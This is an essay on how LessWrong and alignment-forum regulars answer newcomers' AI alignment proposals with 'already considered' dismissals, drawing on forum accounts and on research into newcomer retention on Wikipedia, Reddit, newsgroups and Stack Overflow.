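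When LessWrong discussed Goertzel's essay, one commenter argued that an AI would need empathy to become very intelligent. A regular explained at some length why this reasoning was faulty and, when asked for advice, recommended the parts of the Sequences on reasoning, words and the difficulty of explaining unfamiliar ideas, adding that the commenter could skip the parts on quantum mechanics and AI for now. This was far more useful than "read the Sequences", although being told to skip the material on AI must have seemed odd in an argument about AI. Goertzel himself eventually got a proper exchange in January 2012, when the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a written debate with him, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing the points on which they seemed to agree.

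Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, needed an answer because donors wanted to know whether to support the institute. He took the subject seriously: in notes of a conversation with the institute, GiveWell (2011) had already agreed that an unfriendly AI was a threat to humanity's existence. Karnofsky published his critique on LessWrong in May 2012. RationalWiki's article, which is not a neutral source, summarises it as complaining that the institute argued poorly for its work, didn't engage with mainstream research and avoided testing its claims. He concluded that donations at that stage would work against the institute's own aims, but later retreated from this view.

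The same article describes Karnofsky's critique as the most popular post in LessWrong's history, so many of the site's own readers thought the complaint was worth considering. The following month, Yudkowsky published a reply to one of the objections, that the institute had overlooked AI designed as a tool that gives people answers but takes no action itself. The newcomer with the proof checker is proposing something similar, and since 2012 regulars who are tired of such proposals have been able to link to Yudkowsky's reply.

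### Does serious work require serious reading?

Regulars have a serious defence of long reading lists. The moderator who recommended the twenty hours expected complaints that this was a lot of work, and agreed that it was. Nobody should expect to contribute to the field without working, the moderator wrote, and LessWrong could do without people who had confused opinions and wouldn't put in the time. The announcement compared the site to a university, which can do advanced research only because it doesn't admit everyone. *Yes, a blog*, an essay in praise of LessWrong, pointed out that joining the conversation in classical philosophy always took serious study of its terms and concepts. Twenty hours is modest by these standards, since many university courses take longer.

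All of this is a good reply to somebody who wants to do alignment research, or to overturn a common view without learning why people hold it. It doesn't help a newcomer who has asked where somebody dealt with a particular plan, because they could do all twenty hours and still not know. A student whose lecturer says somebody refuted an idea in the 1970s can ask for the reference and expect to get it. The defence also doesn't suit donors like Kruel, who wanted to check a claim before giving money, not to become a researcher.

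It also assumes that people who do the reading will find the argument and recognise it as an argument. Kruel asked John Baez, a mathematician who had interviewed Yudkowsky, whether he would read the Sequences and the institute's publications if told they would convince him that AI mattered much more than climate change. Baez replied that he had already read most of them and had been interested in the subject since about 1980. Kruel concluded that either there was no strong case or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it. He left out the possibility that Baez had understood the case and thought it weaker than its supporters did.

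A better defence is that the conclusions sound absurd without the reasoning behind them, so a summary would only persuade newcomers to stop reading. When one LessWrong user made this point and challenged others to write a summary anyway, another listed the main conclusions about AI in eight short lines, for fun. A newcomer who dismisses a list like that can at least say which conclusions they reject. Goertzel wrote down all four premises first, so he could name the three he doubted.

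## What do newcomers say these answers did to them?

Newcomers who write about their first months on the forums mostly complain about downvotes, rejected posts and a general air of contempt. Few describe an "already considered" dismissal, so most of this testimony is about rejection more broadly. After being rejected, newcomers usually went quiet, improved more slowly than they might have, left, or thanked their critics.

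### Silence

In 2022, after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Paul Christiano posted a long reply. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research commented that they had privately written a similar list of disagreements. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and added that people who thought they had solutions should talk.

Another commenter told him he had a blind spot about his own position. They argued that when a very respected member writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's efforts are, "a large proportion of people, maybe everybody except recurring characters like Paul Christiano", conclude that "they should just shut up". The commenter didn't say how they knew what other people think. Yudkowsky's essay also gives reasons at length, so the comment isn't about unsourced dismissals.

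A layperson in the same discussion wanted to understand the field but said they would never post their questions or criticisms on LessWrong. Having seen it happen to others, they expected to be put down by Yudkowsky or, if he didn't turn up, by somebody who had learned from his example.

The graduate student then answered Yudkowsky's question, listing their reasons in order of importance and trying to give the true ones, not the flattering ones. The main reason was the effort of turning private notes into a proper post. The second was the fear that, without a known name, they would look like "a self-impressed newcomer with a shallow understanding of the field". They had also expected somebody more established to write a better rebuttal, felt generally anxious about posting, and worried that their anger about the essay would show. About 1% of their hesitation came from having thought of inviting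 Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture in a course they were going to teach at Harvard.

This is the most informative account of silence because the student separates the causes and ranks them. Fear of a dismissive reception contributed, but less than the ordinary effort involved. The student thought the fear had some basis, since LessWrong did get a fair number of shallow posts about alignment. They published the gist of their list once a better-known person had gone first.

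Some accounts of silence are second-hand. *Some reflections on the LW community after several months of active engagement* describes people its author had met who had strong opinions about LessWrong but wouldn't write them down in public, even under a pseudonym. In *Why don’t most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, an academic philosopher who had talked to AI researchers about the site reports their frustration that its members neither understood nor respected their work, which made them reluctant to respect LessWrong's work in return.

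The researchers had other reasons too. They couldn't see how Yudkowsky's approach was supposed to work in mathematics or code, and some thought it too vague to disprove. Replies on LessWrong also can't have silenced people who had never heard of the site. The philosopher's girlfriend had just come back from a major machine learning conference where, by the philosopher's account, one could have attended the whole event without learning that LessWrong existed.

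In September 2025 a senior scientist from another discipline commented on johnswentworth's post about newcomers' first ideas. The scientist wanted to work with alignment researchers but couldn't find opportunities at their level, "despite the widely professed value placed on diverse perspectives". They didn't mention anyone dismissing their ideas. They suggested that workshops reserve some places for experienced outsiders, who might at worst be bored for a few days.

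Newcomers can also go quiet after a kind reply. One new reader, who had trained in psychology before switching to machine learning, posted a list of actions, such as getting involved in policy and educating the public, that they thought would help more than trying to prevent a theoretical AI takeover. A regular strongly agreed, sent links to relevant research and invited them to write a post. The newcomer loved the links but said they hadn't realised LessWrong was "a niche philosophy forum", felt out of their element and probably wouldn't write much for a few months. The regular urged them not to worry and said the forum was far too sceptical of people with their background.

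Some members think a quiet start is healthy. *Listening Before Speaking* (2025) compares joining the rationalist community to learning a language, and recommends listening for a long time before saying much. Its newcomer, "Dan", is invented. In one version he listens to the conversation, and in another he annoys people by making inferences that the Sequences warn against. The post describes Dan as a regular would see him, and a regular couldn't tell from the outside whether a real Dan was listening patiently or had decided that speaking wasn't worth the risk.

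### Slower improvement

In April 2023, when the LessWrong moderators were discussing how strict to be, a new user described getting downvotes and critical comments on their first posts as "a jarring experience". The user had since accepted that the posts weren't good enough, but believed they would have improved and contributed much more if somebody had offered help and friendly advice.

They wanted stricter moderation. They would have preferred a clear rejection to "a death by a thousand cuts", as long as the rejected post went somewhere people could help with it. They suggested marking the rejected posts that could be improved, and hoped that some might reach the front page a couple of weeks later. They also didn't want readers to keep downvoting a post after moderators had rejected it.

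Two later complaints are about votes that came without comments. *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025) describes sometimes spending hours on a post and getting only a couple of downvotes in return, which the writer found "incredibly frustrating". The writer already knew the site's literature and cited it, so "read the Sequences" would have been little help. The writer also thought the site showed a post to far fewer people once its score fell below zero. If so, the first two downvotes make it less likely that anyone will see the post and explain them.

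In *why am i getting downvoted on lesswrong*, a newcomer who had been posting for about four months said they couldn't improve because nobody gave them feedback. Plenty of people replied with feedback. One reader said the downvoted post was full of platitudes, but that a document linked from it began well, with the newcomer's experiments on how deprivation changed their thinking. The reader would have upvoted a post about those. Others recommended a smaller topic, plainer prose and putting the substance in the post itself. The newcomer thanked them and explained what they would change.

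The downvoted post pitched a project to improve humanity, so this isn't an example of someone rejecting an alignment proposal. But it does show how little the votes conveyed, because the author couldn't tell from a score of −13 that the best material was behind the link.

### Leaving

The clearest complaint about unsourced dismissals comes from a newcomer who had written several long essays on AI and competition. They argued that any company or country that slows down to make its AI safe will lose to one that doesn't, so alignment is impossible and AI will cause human extinction. They said they had lost count of how many times people had told them "we've heard this before" without citing anything. In the same thread, a commenter who had only skimmed the main essay compared them to an amateur astronomer telling a conference on diverting an asteroid that the asteroid exists.

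The newcomer challenged the skimmer to link somebody who had already made the exact argument. A reply included three links, one of them to a 2011 write-up on how an arms race could lead developers to neglect safety. The newcomer called it the best reply they had ever received. After reading all three sources, they said none went as far as their own essay. According to the 2011 text, for example, people could probably avoid the danger with enough time and careful central effort, but the newcomer thought they couldn't.

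Those links helped a lot. Before that, the newcomer and the regulars could only argue over whether the newcomer's idea was new. Now they had a specific disagreement about whether competition makes alignment difficult or impossible, and they went on to argue about whether the competitors understand the risk.

The missing citations were one of several grievances, and the newcomer still announced that they were leaving after someone belatedly supplied them. They had concluded that only accepted members could reliably get people to read their work. They said the downvotes alone wouldn't have been such a problem, but it bothered them that people dismissed or misrepresented essays without reading them.

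Moderators can also make someone leave. *issue with ai alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, an EA Forum post, describes an attempt to publish a proposed measure of alignment on LessWrong. By the writer's account, they added detail after hearing that the post was too simple, then simplified it after hearing that it was too complex. A moderator then cited an "overall policy of not reading it in enough detail to make the call" and didn't expect to approve any version as a first post. The writer tried an open thread instead, and LessWrong banned them.

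The moderator said openly that they weren't going to read the post closely, and nobody claimed to have refuted the proposal, so this was different from an "already considered" dismissal. The author saw the episode as a sign of an echo chamber, but when an EA Forum reader told them the post was very hard to follow, they thanked the reader and agreed that it needed reordering and cutting.

Being told to think for themselves can also discourage newcomers. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda describes hearing, as he entered the field, that he had to form his own beliefs about AI safety and not just work on it because smarter people cared. He found this "incredibly stressful" and nearly gave up on the field. He blamed both the message and an unhealthy interpretation of it. He stayed, and was a researcher at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the post.

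### Help

Nicholas Kross credits criticism with changing their direction. In a 2022 comment on the johnswentworth post, Kross recalled a conversation at an effective altruism conference in which somebody did "shoulder John" with them. In this exercise, Wentworth's students learned to predict his objections by imagining him looking over their shoulder. The conversation and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky turned Kross away from "my bad ideas" and towards studying the key problems in more depth. Kross concluded that the ideas had really been research topics, the same complaint Evan Hubinger made about newcomers' ideas under that post.

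Kross was, in effect, told no and was glad of it, but this happened face to face, with somebody who went through the objections. A commenter on *Listening Before Speaking* said it saved them time when people read the basics about AI risk before talking to them, but suspected this was much less efficient for the newcomer. In conversation, the commenter could choose what to explain based on what the newcomer had misunderstood.

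Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that the field had probably suffered on average from people training a mental model of Yudkowsky that led them to think in a crude version of his terms. A newcomer affected this way would still feel helped and say so.

Bluntness also has supporters. Under Christiano's reply, a commenter who called themselves a nobody said they would go to Yudkowsky first if he offered to judge their plans. They trusted him to notice if a nobody had good ideas because they thought he so obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive.

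*A decade of lurking, a month of posting* (2023) is the most favorable account. Its author had read LessWrong for over ten years before contributing and called the first month "overwhelmingly positive". A member of the moderation team gave feedback on a draft through the site's feedback service, which the author thought improved the post. The author urged other silent readers to join in and told them to expect a welcome, even after some early downvotes, if they understood and respected the community's norms.

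This author had unusual advantages, though, because they agreed with almost everything Yudkowsky wrote and had long taken part in New York's rationalist gatherings. They started posting partly because they were alarmed by how well readers received AI posts that seemed "fundamentally confused", especially ones that rejected Yudkowsky's views. One commenter worried that calling such posts confused would discourage people who disagreed with Yudkowsky.

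The author admitted leaving this charge unsupported, and another commenter asked for a detailed list of objections. The author replied with links to their earlier arguments against the posts in question and a short summary of what they saw as the two main confusions. This gave the people criticised in the original sweeping dismissal something they could answer.

A newcomer can also be both helped and hurt in the same thread. One ran a first post through a chatbot to make it sound more polite, hoping that LessWrong would "at least not despise" it. They had a bad experience with some users, but they also got kind advice and relevant reading suggestions, and decided that using the chatbot might have been a mistake.

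### People who never write about it

Most people who give up on a forum have no reason to explain why, least of all on that forum. In 2025, LessWrong's morning queue held about 30 new users, and Raemon had the impression that moderators rejected probably more than three quarters of them because a language model had written their posts. That would be about 22 people a day, or 8,000 a year. The impression may be too high, and many of those people may not have cared much, but a dozen written accounts would still be fewer than one morning's rejections.

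Asking members for their opinions doesn't solve this problem, because the people who answer are still there. In the feedback thread *how do you feel about lesswrong these days*, one user wrote that they loved the site and had better discussions there than anywhere else online. They added that their experience might be unusual because they weren't very engaged in the alignment discussion and posted about things like fertility.

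Counting posts can mislead in a similar way. In *laserfiche's shortform*, laserfiche looked through 48 LessWrong posts filed under AI safety materials and found two by users whom the site marked as new. Both were first posts, and they had the only negative scores on the list, −8 and −12. laserfiche thought that one of the two newcomers had clearly suffered over the work and asked whether it was wise to discourage such people. But somebody whose first post had gone well would probably have lost the newcomer's mark by the time laserfiche looked.

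Newcomers who do write about their experience have a motive to blame closed-minded readers rather than a bad post, and they often can't tell which was at fault. The newcomer who asked about downvotes began by saying that their posts and comments kept getting downvoted. When a reader pointed out that only one post had a really low score, the newcomer agreed and thought that one bad start had affected how they saw everything since.

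Regulars don't always know the cause either. Commenters variously told the essayist who wrote about competition that the work looked political, was too long, relied on AI, or made an argument the community already knew. Several commenters hadn't read the work properly.

The favourable accounts have the same weakness. People who stayed may credit harsh criticism with progress they would have made anyway, and Kross might have found the key problems without the conversation at the conference. The new user of April 2023 might have improved faster with friendly advice, as they believed, or might have left after a few posts, like many people on any website. Newcomers can't know how a different reply would have affected them. Researchers studying other online communities have addressed this problem by comparing large numbers of newcomers who received different replies.

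## Do such answers make newcomers leave?

Nobody seems to have measured whether these dismissals make newcomers leave an alignment forum. A direct test would group newcomers who wrote similar first posts by whether they got an "already considered" dismissal, a reply with sources or no reply, then compare how many in each group posted again. The figures that LessWrong and the effective altruism movement have published measure other things.

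*Data Analysis of LW*, a 2019 post from the LessWrong team, grouped accounts by how long ago they had first posted, commented, voted or read something, and totaled each group's monthly activity. Accounts up to 90 days old were posting about as much as new accounts had in earlier years but commenting less, probably because comments had fallen across the site. Monthly totals don't show who came back, though, since a hundred newcomers who write two comments each produce the same total as two hundred who write one and leave. The team also believed that many old members had opened new accounts when the site relaunched, which would mean that some of the "new" users weren't newcomers.

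The effective altruism figures measure whether people stay in the movement, not whether they post on its forum a second time. They also depend heavily on the method. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics*, an EA Forum post, quotes Peter Wildeford's retention estimate of around 27%, which he based on people who answered the movement's survey from the same email address in different years. Wildeford commented that he trusted his other method more, which showed roughly 60% of people still around after four or five years.

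LessWrong holds most of the records needed for a proper study, including newcomers' first posts, the replies to them and what the newcomers did next. But a newcomer who stops posting may still be reading. According to one reply in the LessWrong thread *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, the site's weekly audience was about 4,000 logged-in users and 40,000 logged-out ones.

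The available measurements of how replies affect newcomers come from newsgroups, Wikipedia, Reddit, news sites, Stack Overflow and a website for bargain hunters.

### A reply of any kind

The classic study, Joyce and Kraut's *Predicting Continued Participation in Newsgroups* (2006), followed 2,777 people who had just posted for the first time in one of six public newsgroups, an older kind of internet discussion board. About 61% of them got a reply, and 56% of those posted again, compared with 44% of the people who got no reply. Neither the tone of the first reply nor whether it answered the newcomer's question predicted who would post again.

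Taken at face value, this suggests that newcomers are more likely to stay after a bare dismissal than after no reply, and that a proper answer makes them no more likely to stay than a dismissal does. That would weaken the case for asking regulars to spend time finding links.

But people who were going to stay anyway may write the kind of posts that attract replies. *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities* (Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues, 2025) quotes Joyce and Kraut's warning that they couldn't say for certain that the reply caused the second post. A study of Wikipedia gives some idea of how much this matters.

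English Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor at random, and about a quarter of the questions that newcomers send to their mentors never get a reply. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, collected the first questions of 34,073 newcomers and checked whether each person edited an article in the 14 days after the reply. The share who did was 4.6 percentage points higher among newcomers who got an answer than among those who didn't. When they compared people who were alike on 164 characteristics, such as their editing history and the wording of their question, the gap shrank to 1.8 points (22.2% against an estimated 20.3%). So more than half of the apparent benefit came from mentors replying more often to people who would have edited anyway. If newsgroups worked the same way, the 12-point gap there greatly overstates the effect of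 a reply.

Even the 1.8-point estimate is a little fragile. Newcomers edit most in the first few hours after asking, so the result depends on when measurement starts for those who never got a reply. Zhou and colleagues assigned them hypothetical reply times drawn from the real delays (the median was 5.7 hours). When the researchers measured everyone from the time of the question instead, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and was consistent with zero. The result would also lose statistical significance if an unmeasured trait, such as having plenty of free time, were even weakly linked to both getting replies and editing.

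The effect varied with what people asked. Some questions belong in more than one row of this table.

| What the newcomer asked about | Newcomers | Effect of a reply, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to do something specific | 15,750 | +2.4 | +0.7 to +4.1 |
| Rules and norms | 5,974 | +3.4 | +0.3 to +6.6 |
| Feedback on their existing work | 1,864 | +4.0 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
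| What to work on | 4,528 | −1.6 | −4.6 to +1.2 |
| Nothing substantive (greetings, off-topic messages) | 6,424 | +0.6 | −1.1 to +2.1 |

Someone who posts an alignment proposal is more or less asking for feedback on their work. The row for feedback requests has the largest estimate but also the least certain one, because few people asked for feedback. Questions about how to do something were the most common, but they are a poor match for posting a proposal, because a question like "How do I add a citation?" has an agreed answer, and a mentor who gives it isn't telling the newcomer that their idea is worthless.

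Zhou and colleagues also found that a reply's speed was most strongly associated with more editing, followed by how closely it stuck to the subject of the question. They then read 54 cases in which newcomers with similar questions and histories either kept editing or stopped. Among those who kept editing, 61% had received an answer in the reply itself and not just a pointer to a help page, compared with 31% of those who stopped. This comes closest to comparing the top steps of the five-step scale, where a regular either answers the proposal or links to someone else's answer. The sample is very small, though. The percentages fit a split of 18 people who kept editing and 36 who stopped, which would mean that 11 people in each group got a direct answer. One person did all the coding, and Zhou and colleagues treat the result as an idea for an experiment.

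It is also hard to reconcile with Joyce and Kraut's finding that answering the question made no difference. Newsgroup users may have wanted company as much as information, or one of the findings may be wrong, which wouldn't be surprising with 54 cases.

### Rejection

A dismissal is a kind of rejection. A very common kind on Wikipedia is the revert, in which one editor undoes another's change. *Don't bite the newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) found that newcomers were less likely to stay after an experienced editor reverted them. Zhou and colleagues summarise the work as finding that this held even when the newcomer's edit was poor enough to justify the revert, and that such reverts became more frequent over time. *The rise and decline of an open collaboration system* (Halfaker and other colleagues, 2013) examined why Wikipedia had been losing editors since 2007. It attributed the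 decline to rules that had grown more complicated, quality-control tools that hit newcomers especially hard, and a community that had become more inclined to shut people out.

I think this is the best reason to worry about correct dismissals. A regular may be right that boxing fails and still drive away a newcomer who would have had a better idea a year later. LessWrong's history is uncomfortably similar, since its moderators also became stricter when more people arrived than they could handle.

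The comparison has limits. A revert removes the newcomer's work from the page, whereas a dismissed post stays up and other people can still defend it. An alignment plan may take weeks to write, while fixing a date on Wikipedia may take two minutes, and the extra effort could make a dismissed newcomer more determined to stay or more hurt. Halfaker and his colleagues did not assign reverts at random, and people who make poor edits may be less committed to begin with. A decline in editors across a site can also have many causes besides the treatment of newcomers.

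*Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (2012) randomised the wording of the pre-written warnings that Wikipedia editors send to people whose edits they have undone. The version that worked best depended on why the newcomer had joined. If alignment forums are similar, no single wording of "people have considered this" will suit both a passer-by with an objection and someone who hopes to change careers.

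Two studies of Reddit provide evidence on whether the content of a reply matters. *Do First Encounters Make or Break New Users?* (Klugman, 2023) examined 700,000 first posts that had each received exactly one comment, and found that the comment's text helped predict whether the poster would return. *No Love Among Haters* (2023) matched people who got a reply to their first comment with similar people who didn't. Those who got a reply were less likely to become engaged in the community in 25 hateful subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), but more likely to in other subreddits of similar size. First replies in the hateful subreddits were also more toxic and attacked the poster more often.

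The Reddit studies make it harder to maintain that any reply is as good as any other, but they don't establish that hostile replies drive people off, or that Joyce and Kraut missed this effect because too few of the replies they studied were hostile enough. Hateful subreddits also differ from ordinary ones in what their members believe, and a first reply there may put people off by revealing those beliefs. A curt answer on LessWrong is also much milder than abuse.

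### People who stay and get worse

People who get a bad reception may post more rather than less. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) compared the later behaviour of people whose comments on four large news sites had drawn good and bad votes. Those who were voted down went on to write more, their later comments were of lower quality, and they voted other people down more. Praise had no comparable effect on how much or how well people wrote. The users most likely to leave were those who had received no feedback at all.

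A commenter on *How does voting answering and question closure affect new users*, an analysis of a question-and-answer site, had the same suspicion. The analysis suggested that downvotes encouraged people to keep asking. The commenter's gut feeling was that many of these people had just asked a second bad question and been downvoted again, and they added that the site might not want everyone to return.

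If this happened on an alignment forum, a study that counted only departures would miss the damage. A newcomer who gets three bare dismissals might write a fourth, angrier post, and the study would count them as retained. Regulars would see more bad posts and have less patience for the next newcomer.

There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over in full. An argument under a news story takes little effort to continue, and nobody there is hoping for a job or for respect from the other commenters. LessWrong also limits how often heavily downvoted users can post, so they can't respond by posting a lot more. And Cheng and his colleagues studied votes, which give their target even less to argue with than "people considered this years ago" does. The finding about silence does seem relevant to both places, so regulars who ignore a familiar idea may not keep more people than regulars who dismiss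 it, even though ignoring it is gentler.

### Kinder treatment

Some researchers have instead tested whether treating newcomers better makes more of them stay. The best-known experiment involves the Teahouse, a page where new Wikipedia editors can ask questions and get prompt, polite answers from experienced ones.

According to Meta-Wiki's project page on the study, *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015), the first round covered 14,766 new editors who had made at least five edits within two days of registering and had no serious warnings. On each of 71 days, 50 editors chosen at random joined the control group, which got no invitation. Screening left 3,092 controls and 11,674 invited editors. The comparison counted all invited editors, including those who never used the invitation, so it didn't credit the Teahouse with the enthusiasm of people who choose to visit it.

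Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, reported that new editors invited to the Teahouse stayed at a higher rate, in both the short and the long term. The early results were weaker. The project page describes six comparisons, using two activity thresholds over three periods, and two were significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.031. Running six tests raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%, and neither result meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a Bonferroni correction would set. The published paper also had a second round of data, so this calculation doesn't show whether its findings hold.

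It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the answers people got at the Teahouse. In the two comparisons that passed, invited editors were over 10% more likely than the controls to still be active, and one comparison covered the period three to four weeks after registration. But according to figures posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's engineers and researchers track their work, 31% of the invited editors who visited the Teahouse waited a month or more before going, so the answers they got there can't have kept them editing in the fourth week. Perhaps the friendly invitation accounts for part of the difference.

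If so, other friendly messages should help too, but an experiment on French Wikipedia suggests that they don't. A Cornell University team tested welcome messages, some offering help from a human mentor, on 57,084 new accounts (Bayer, 2021, *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*). Neither version had a detectable effect on whether people edited within a week or on how much time they contributed. The team suggested that the Teahouse result might be a false positive. Software meant to help newcomers hasn't done much better. Newcomers loved a tutorial game, but in a randomised test it didn't change how much they went on to edit (Community Data Science Collective, *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*). *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) found that a special page for newcomers led slightly more of them to make a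 first edit, but no more of them to return.

Recognition from the community has worked better for keeping newcomers. In an experiment on German Wikipedia that Zhou and colleagues cite, 42% of newcomers who got a symbolic award were active the next month, compared with 35% of those who didn't.

The Teahouse is more like LessWrong's open threads for introductory AI questions than a regular's reply to a post. Its invitations also went to people whom nobody had seriously warned. None of these experiments shows how a kind word affects someone who has just been told that their idea is old.

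Pethig and colleagues came closer to that situation by studying how existing members behave. In October 2016 a bargain-sharing website began showing a note above the comment box on each newcomer's first post, saying that the person was new and asking readers to help with tips or just say thanks. The site doesn't seem to have announced the change or made other large ones at the time, so it works as a natural experiment. Newcomers' posts got 54% more comments, and the comments were more positive. The newcomers were also 10% more likely to post another bargain within a year. Their later posts were no better, though, probably because the extra comments didn't teach them how to find good bargains.

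LessWrong already marks new users, but regulars aren't asked to treat them any differently. A prompt like this one might make regulars friendlier and persuade a few more newcomers to stay. But the result on quality suggests that if regulars said "already considered" more warmly, still without explaining why the idea fails, the newcomer would be left with the same proposal and the same mistake in it. Alignment newcomers presumably need that explanation more, because a plan for controlling an AI is much harder to judge than a bargain.

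Ford, Lustig and colleagues (2018) tested supplying that kind of information in *"We Don't Do That Here"*. For a month, they sent novices who were drafting a question for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to a chat room where experienced users commented on the draft. Mentored questions scored 50% higher on average than unmentored ones. The score measures the quality of the question, not whether its author came back. Still, the result fits with the lurker of ten years who credited LessWrong's feedback service with improving a first post. In both cases the author received criticism before publication, when they could still use it and nobody else was watching.

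### Closing a question as a duplicate

Stack Overflow also has an official way to tell people that somebody has already answered their question. Users with enough reputation points can vote to close a question as a duplicate, and must pick the earlier question they think it repeats. Closing normally takes three votes, or one from a user with a gold badge in the subject. A notice above the closed question links to the earlier one. Nobody can add new answers, but the page usually stays up so people who search in the same words can follow the link. If the asker thinks the two questions differ, they can edit theirs to explain how, and users can vote to reopen it.

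A Stack Overflow user who closes a question as a duplicate must link to an earlier question, while a regular on LessWrong can write "people considered this years ago" without having any page in mind. A closure is therefore like a sourced reply, because the asker can open the earlier page and see whether it fits. But it needn't explain why the old answer applies. If the newcomer with the proof checker got a link to a discussion of AIs that chat with their keepers, they would know which argument the regular meant but would still have to work out whether it covered their version.

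A closure is also harsher than a link in a comment, since it stops other people from answering. A newcomer who gets a mistaken link under a LessWrong post loses a few minutes, and somebody else can still reply to the actual proposal. After a mistaken closure, the asker has to persuade people to reopen the question before anyone can answer it.

The effect of duplicate closure on later participation is hard to establish. *At Least I Know Why!* (Ahmed, Farhat and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people who had engaged with the official guidance on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, coped better when the site closed their questions. The idea is that a rejection hurts less if you know the rule behind it. But the paper frames this around closure in general, and duplicate closure is unusual because the asker may still get a working answer. Combining duplicates with questions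 closed for being vague or off-topic could hide this difference.

One could compare questions that stopped at two duplicate votes with similar questions that got a third, and see which askers returned. That would control for some of the differences in question quality, though probably not all of them.

A person who doesn't return isn't necessarily unhappy. Somebody whose program crashes has no reason to post again if the linked answer fixes it. Some alignment newcomers are in the same position. A physicist who spends an evening on a boxing plan, follows a link, sees the flaw and goes back to physics has been helped by the forum. But alignment newcomers can't test the old answer by running code, as a programmer can. They have to judge the linked argument, and experienced researchers may disagree about it.

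Long-standing members of Stack Overflow have a complaint similar to the regulars'. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) describes their irritation with "help vampires", who ask questions they could have resolved with a little effort, while newcomers complain that others have already answered all the easy questions. More and more questions were going unanswered, being deleted or being otherwise moderated. The paper takes this as a sign that the average post was getting worse, but stricter moderators would produce the same trend.

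Pethig and colleagues also mention a 2017 study by Yan and Jian, which suggested that newcomers who receive high-quality answers might contribute less afterwards because they conclude that the community doesn't need them. That study was also observational, but the same thing could happen to an alignment newcomer who follows a link and finds their own idea there, worked out better than they could have done it. A regular could reduce the risk by adding a sentence about which part of the problem is still open, which a closure notice can't do.

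## Do they amount to gatekeeping?

Gatekeeping, in the neutral sense, is any control by insiders over who may take part or be heard. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum clearly do some of this, since LessWrong's moderators reject posts and the Alignment Forum admits members by invitation. A regular who writes "people considered this years ago" doesn't stop anyone from posting, but other readers may take the remark as permission to skip the proposal. Critics usually make a more serious charge, that insiders turn people away to protect their own beliefs. The insiders reply that they are protecting the quality of the discussion.

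### The 2012 dispute over exclusivity

In 2012 a LessWrong user complained in a post that the site wasn't exclusive enough. The user called the site a "phyg", which is "cult" in a simple letter-substitution code, so that search engines wouldn't associate LessWrong with cults. One commenter replied that hiding the word made LessWrong look more like a cult.

The user thought LessWrong had a better ratio of good discussion to noise than anywhere else, and that most of the remaining noise came from people repeating mistakes the Sequences had already addressed. The user could have pointed these people to the right essay, but wrote, "that's actually not what I want to do with my time here". The user also admitted that some critics had read everything and still had intelligent objections, but they were hard to distinguish from people repeating old mistakes, "So I just ignore it all and miss a lot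 of good stuff."

A lawyer who came to the site for its essays on bias took the post to mean that people like them should leave. The user answered that nobody had to read everything, and that the problem was "dumb posts" about AI and heavy philosophy by people who hadn't read the material on those subjects. Another commenter, who had earned over 1,000 karma while still partway through the essays, asked whether that made them noise. One supporter of the post wrote that people should read and understand all the Sequences or go somewhere else. After several objections, the supporter withdrew that demand and asked only that people make an effort.

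Members also disagreed about which mistakes deserved downvotes. One said that readers reliably downvoted misunderstandings of the core essays, but not misunderstandings of AI or metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). This member wanted more people to read Yudkowsky on those subjects so that they could downvote those mistakes too. Another was happy to downvote people who didn't understand that a belief should affect what you expect to observe, but thought it was a mistake to downvote people for rejecting Yudkowsky's moral intuitions. A third asked whether readers had ever agreed on what the metaethics essays were meant to show.

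A regular can hardly fault a newcomer for ignoring earlier discussions that didn't settle the question. "You should have read this first" is a fair demand when the text does settle it, but a regular can just as easily say it about a text that only states the community's prevailing opinion.

One commenter credited LessWrong users with using "read the sequences" as a counterargument less often, having seen it only once in the past week or two. The commenter was more worried that the site "deals politely with intelligent criticism, but it rarely internalizes it". They could not remember anyone repudiating a major point of the Sequences, although they expected a work of that length to contain some errors. A few parts, including the metaethics essays, had fallen out of use, but apparently because people lost interest rather than because critics had persuaded anyone.

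This was one member's memory, and a lack of repudiations could also mean that the work was mostly right. But there was plenty of criticism to consider. Physicists and physics students had objected to the quantum mechanics essays, and one commenter argued that Yudkowsky had stopped learning the subject too early and that his conclusions therefore rested on metaphysical assumptions.

Some criticism never reached the site. One reader had spent years on a mailing list about Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, and thought Stirner had more to say about metaethics than the Sequences did. They considered writing an article on the contrast but didn't, because the thought of working through Yudkowsky's argument to "repudiate" it filled them with "a vast ennui". Another member encouraged them to post about Stirner anyway. Asking newcomers to address earlier work is reasonable when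 they share its assumptions, but a newcomer who rejects those assumptions may have to write a long commentary on a text they consider irrelevant before anybody will look at their own idea.

### Rejection notices

LessWrong's moderators became stricter with new users in 2023 because of the volume of submissions, and they wrote standard reasons for rejecting a first post or comment. They published many of these reasons in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. A moderator ticks a box and the author receives a paragraph of explanation. Moderators often add a personal message or send one instead.

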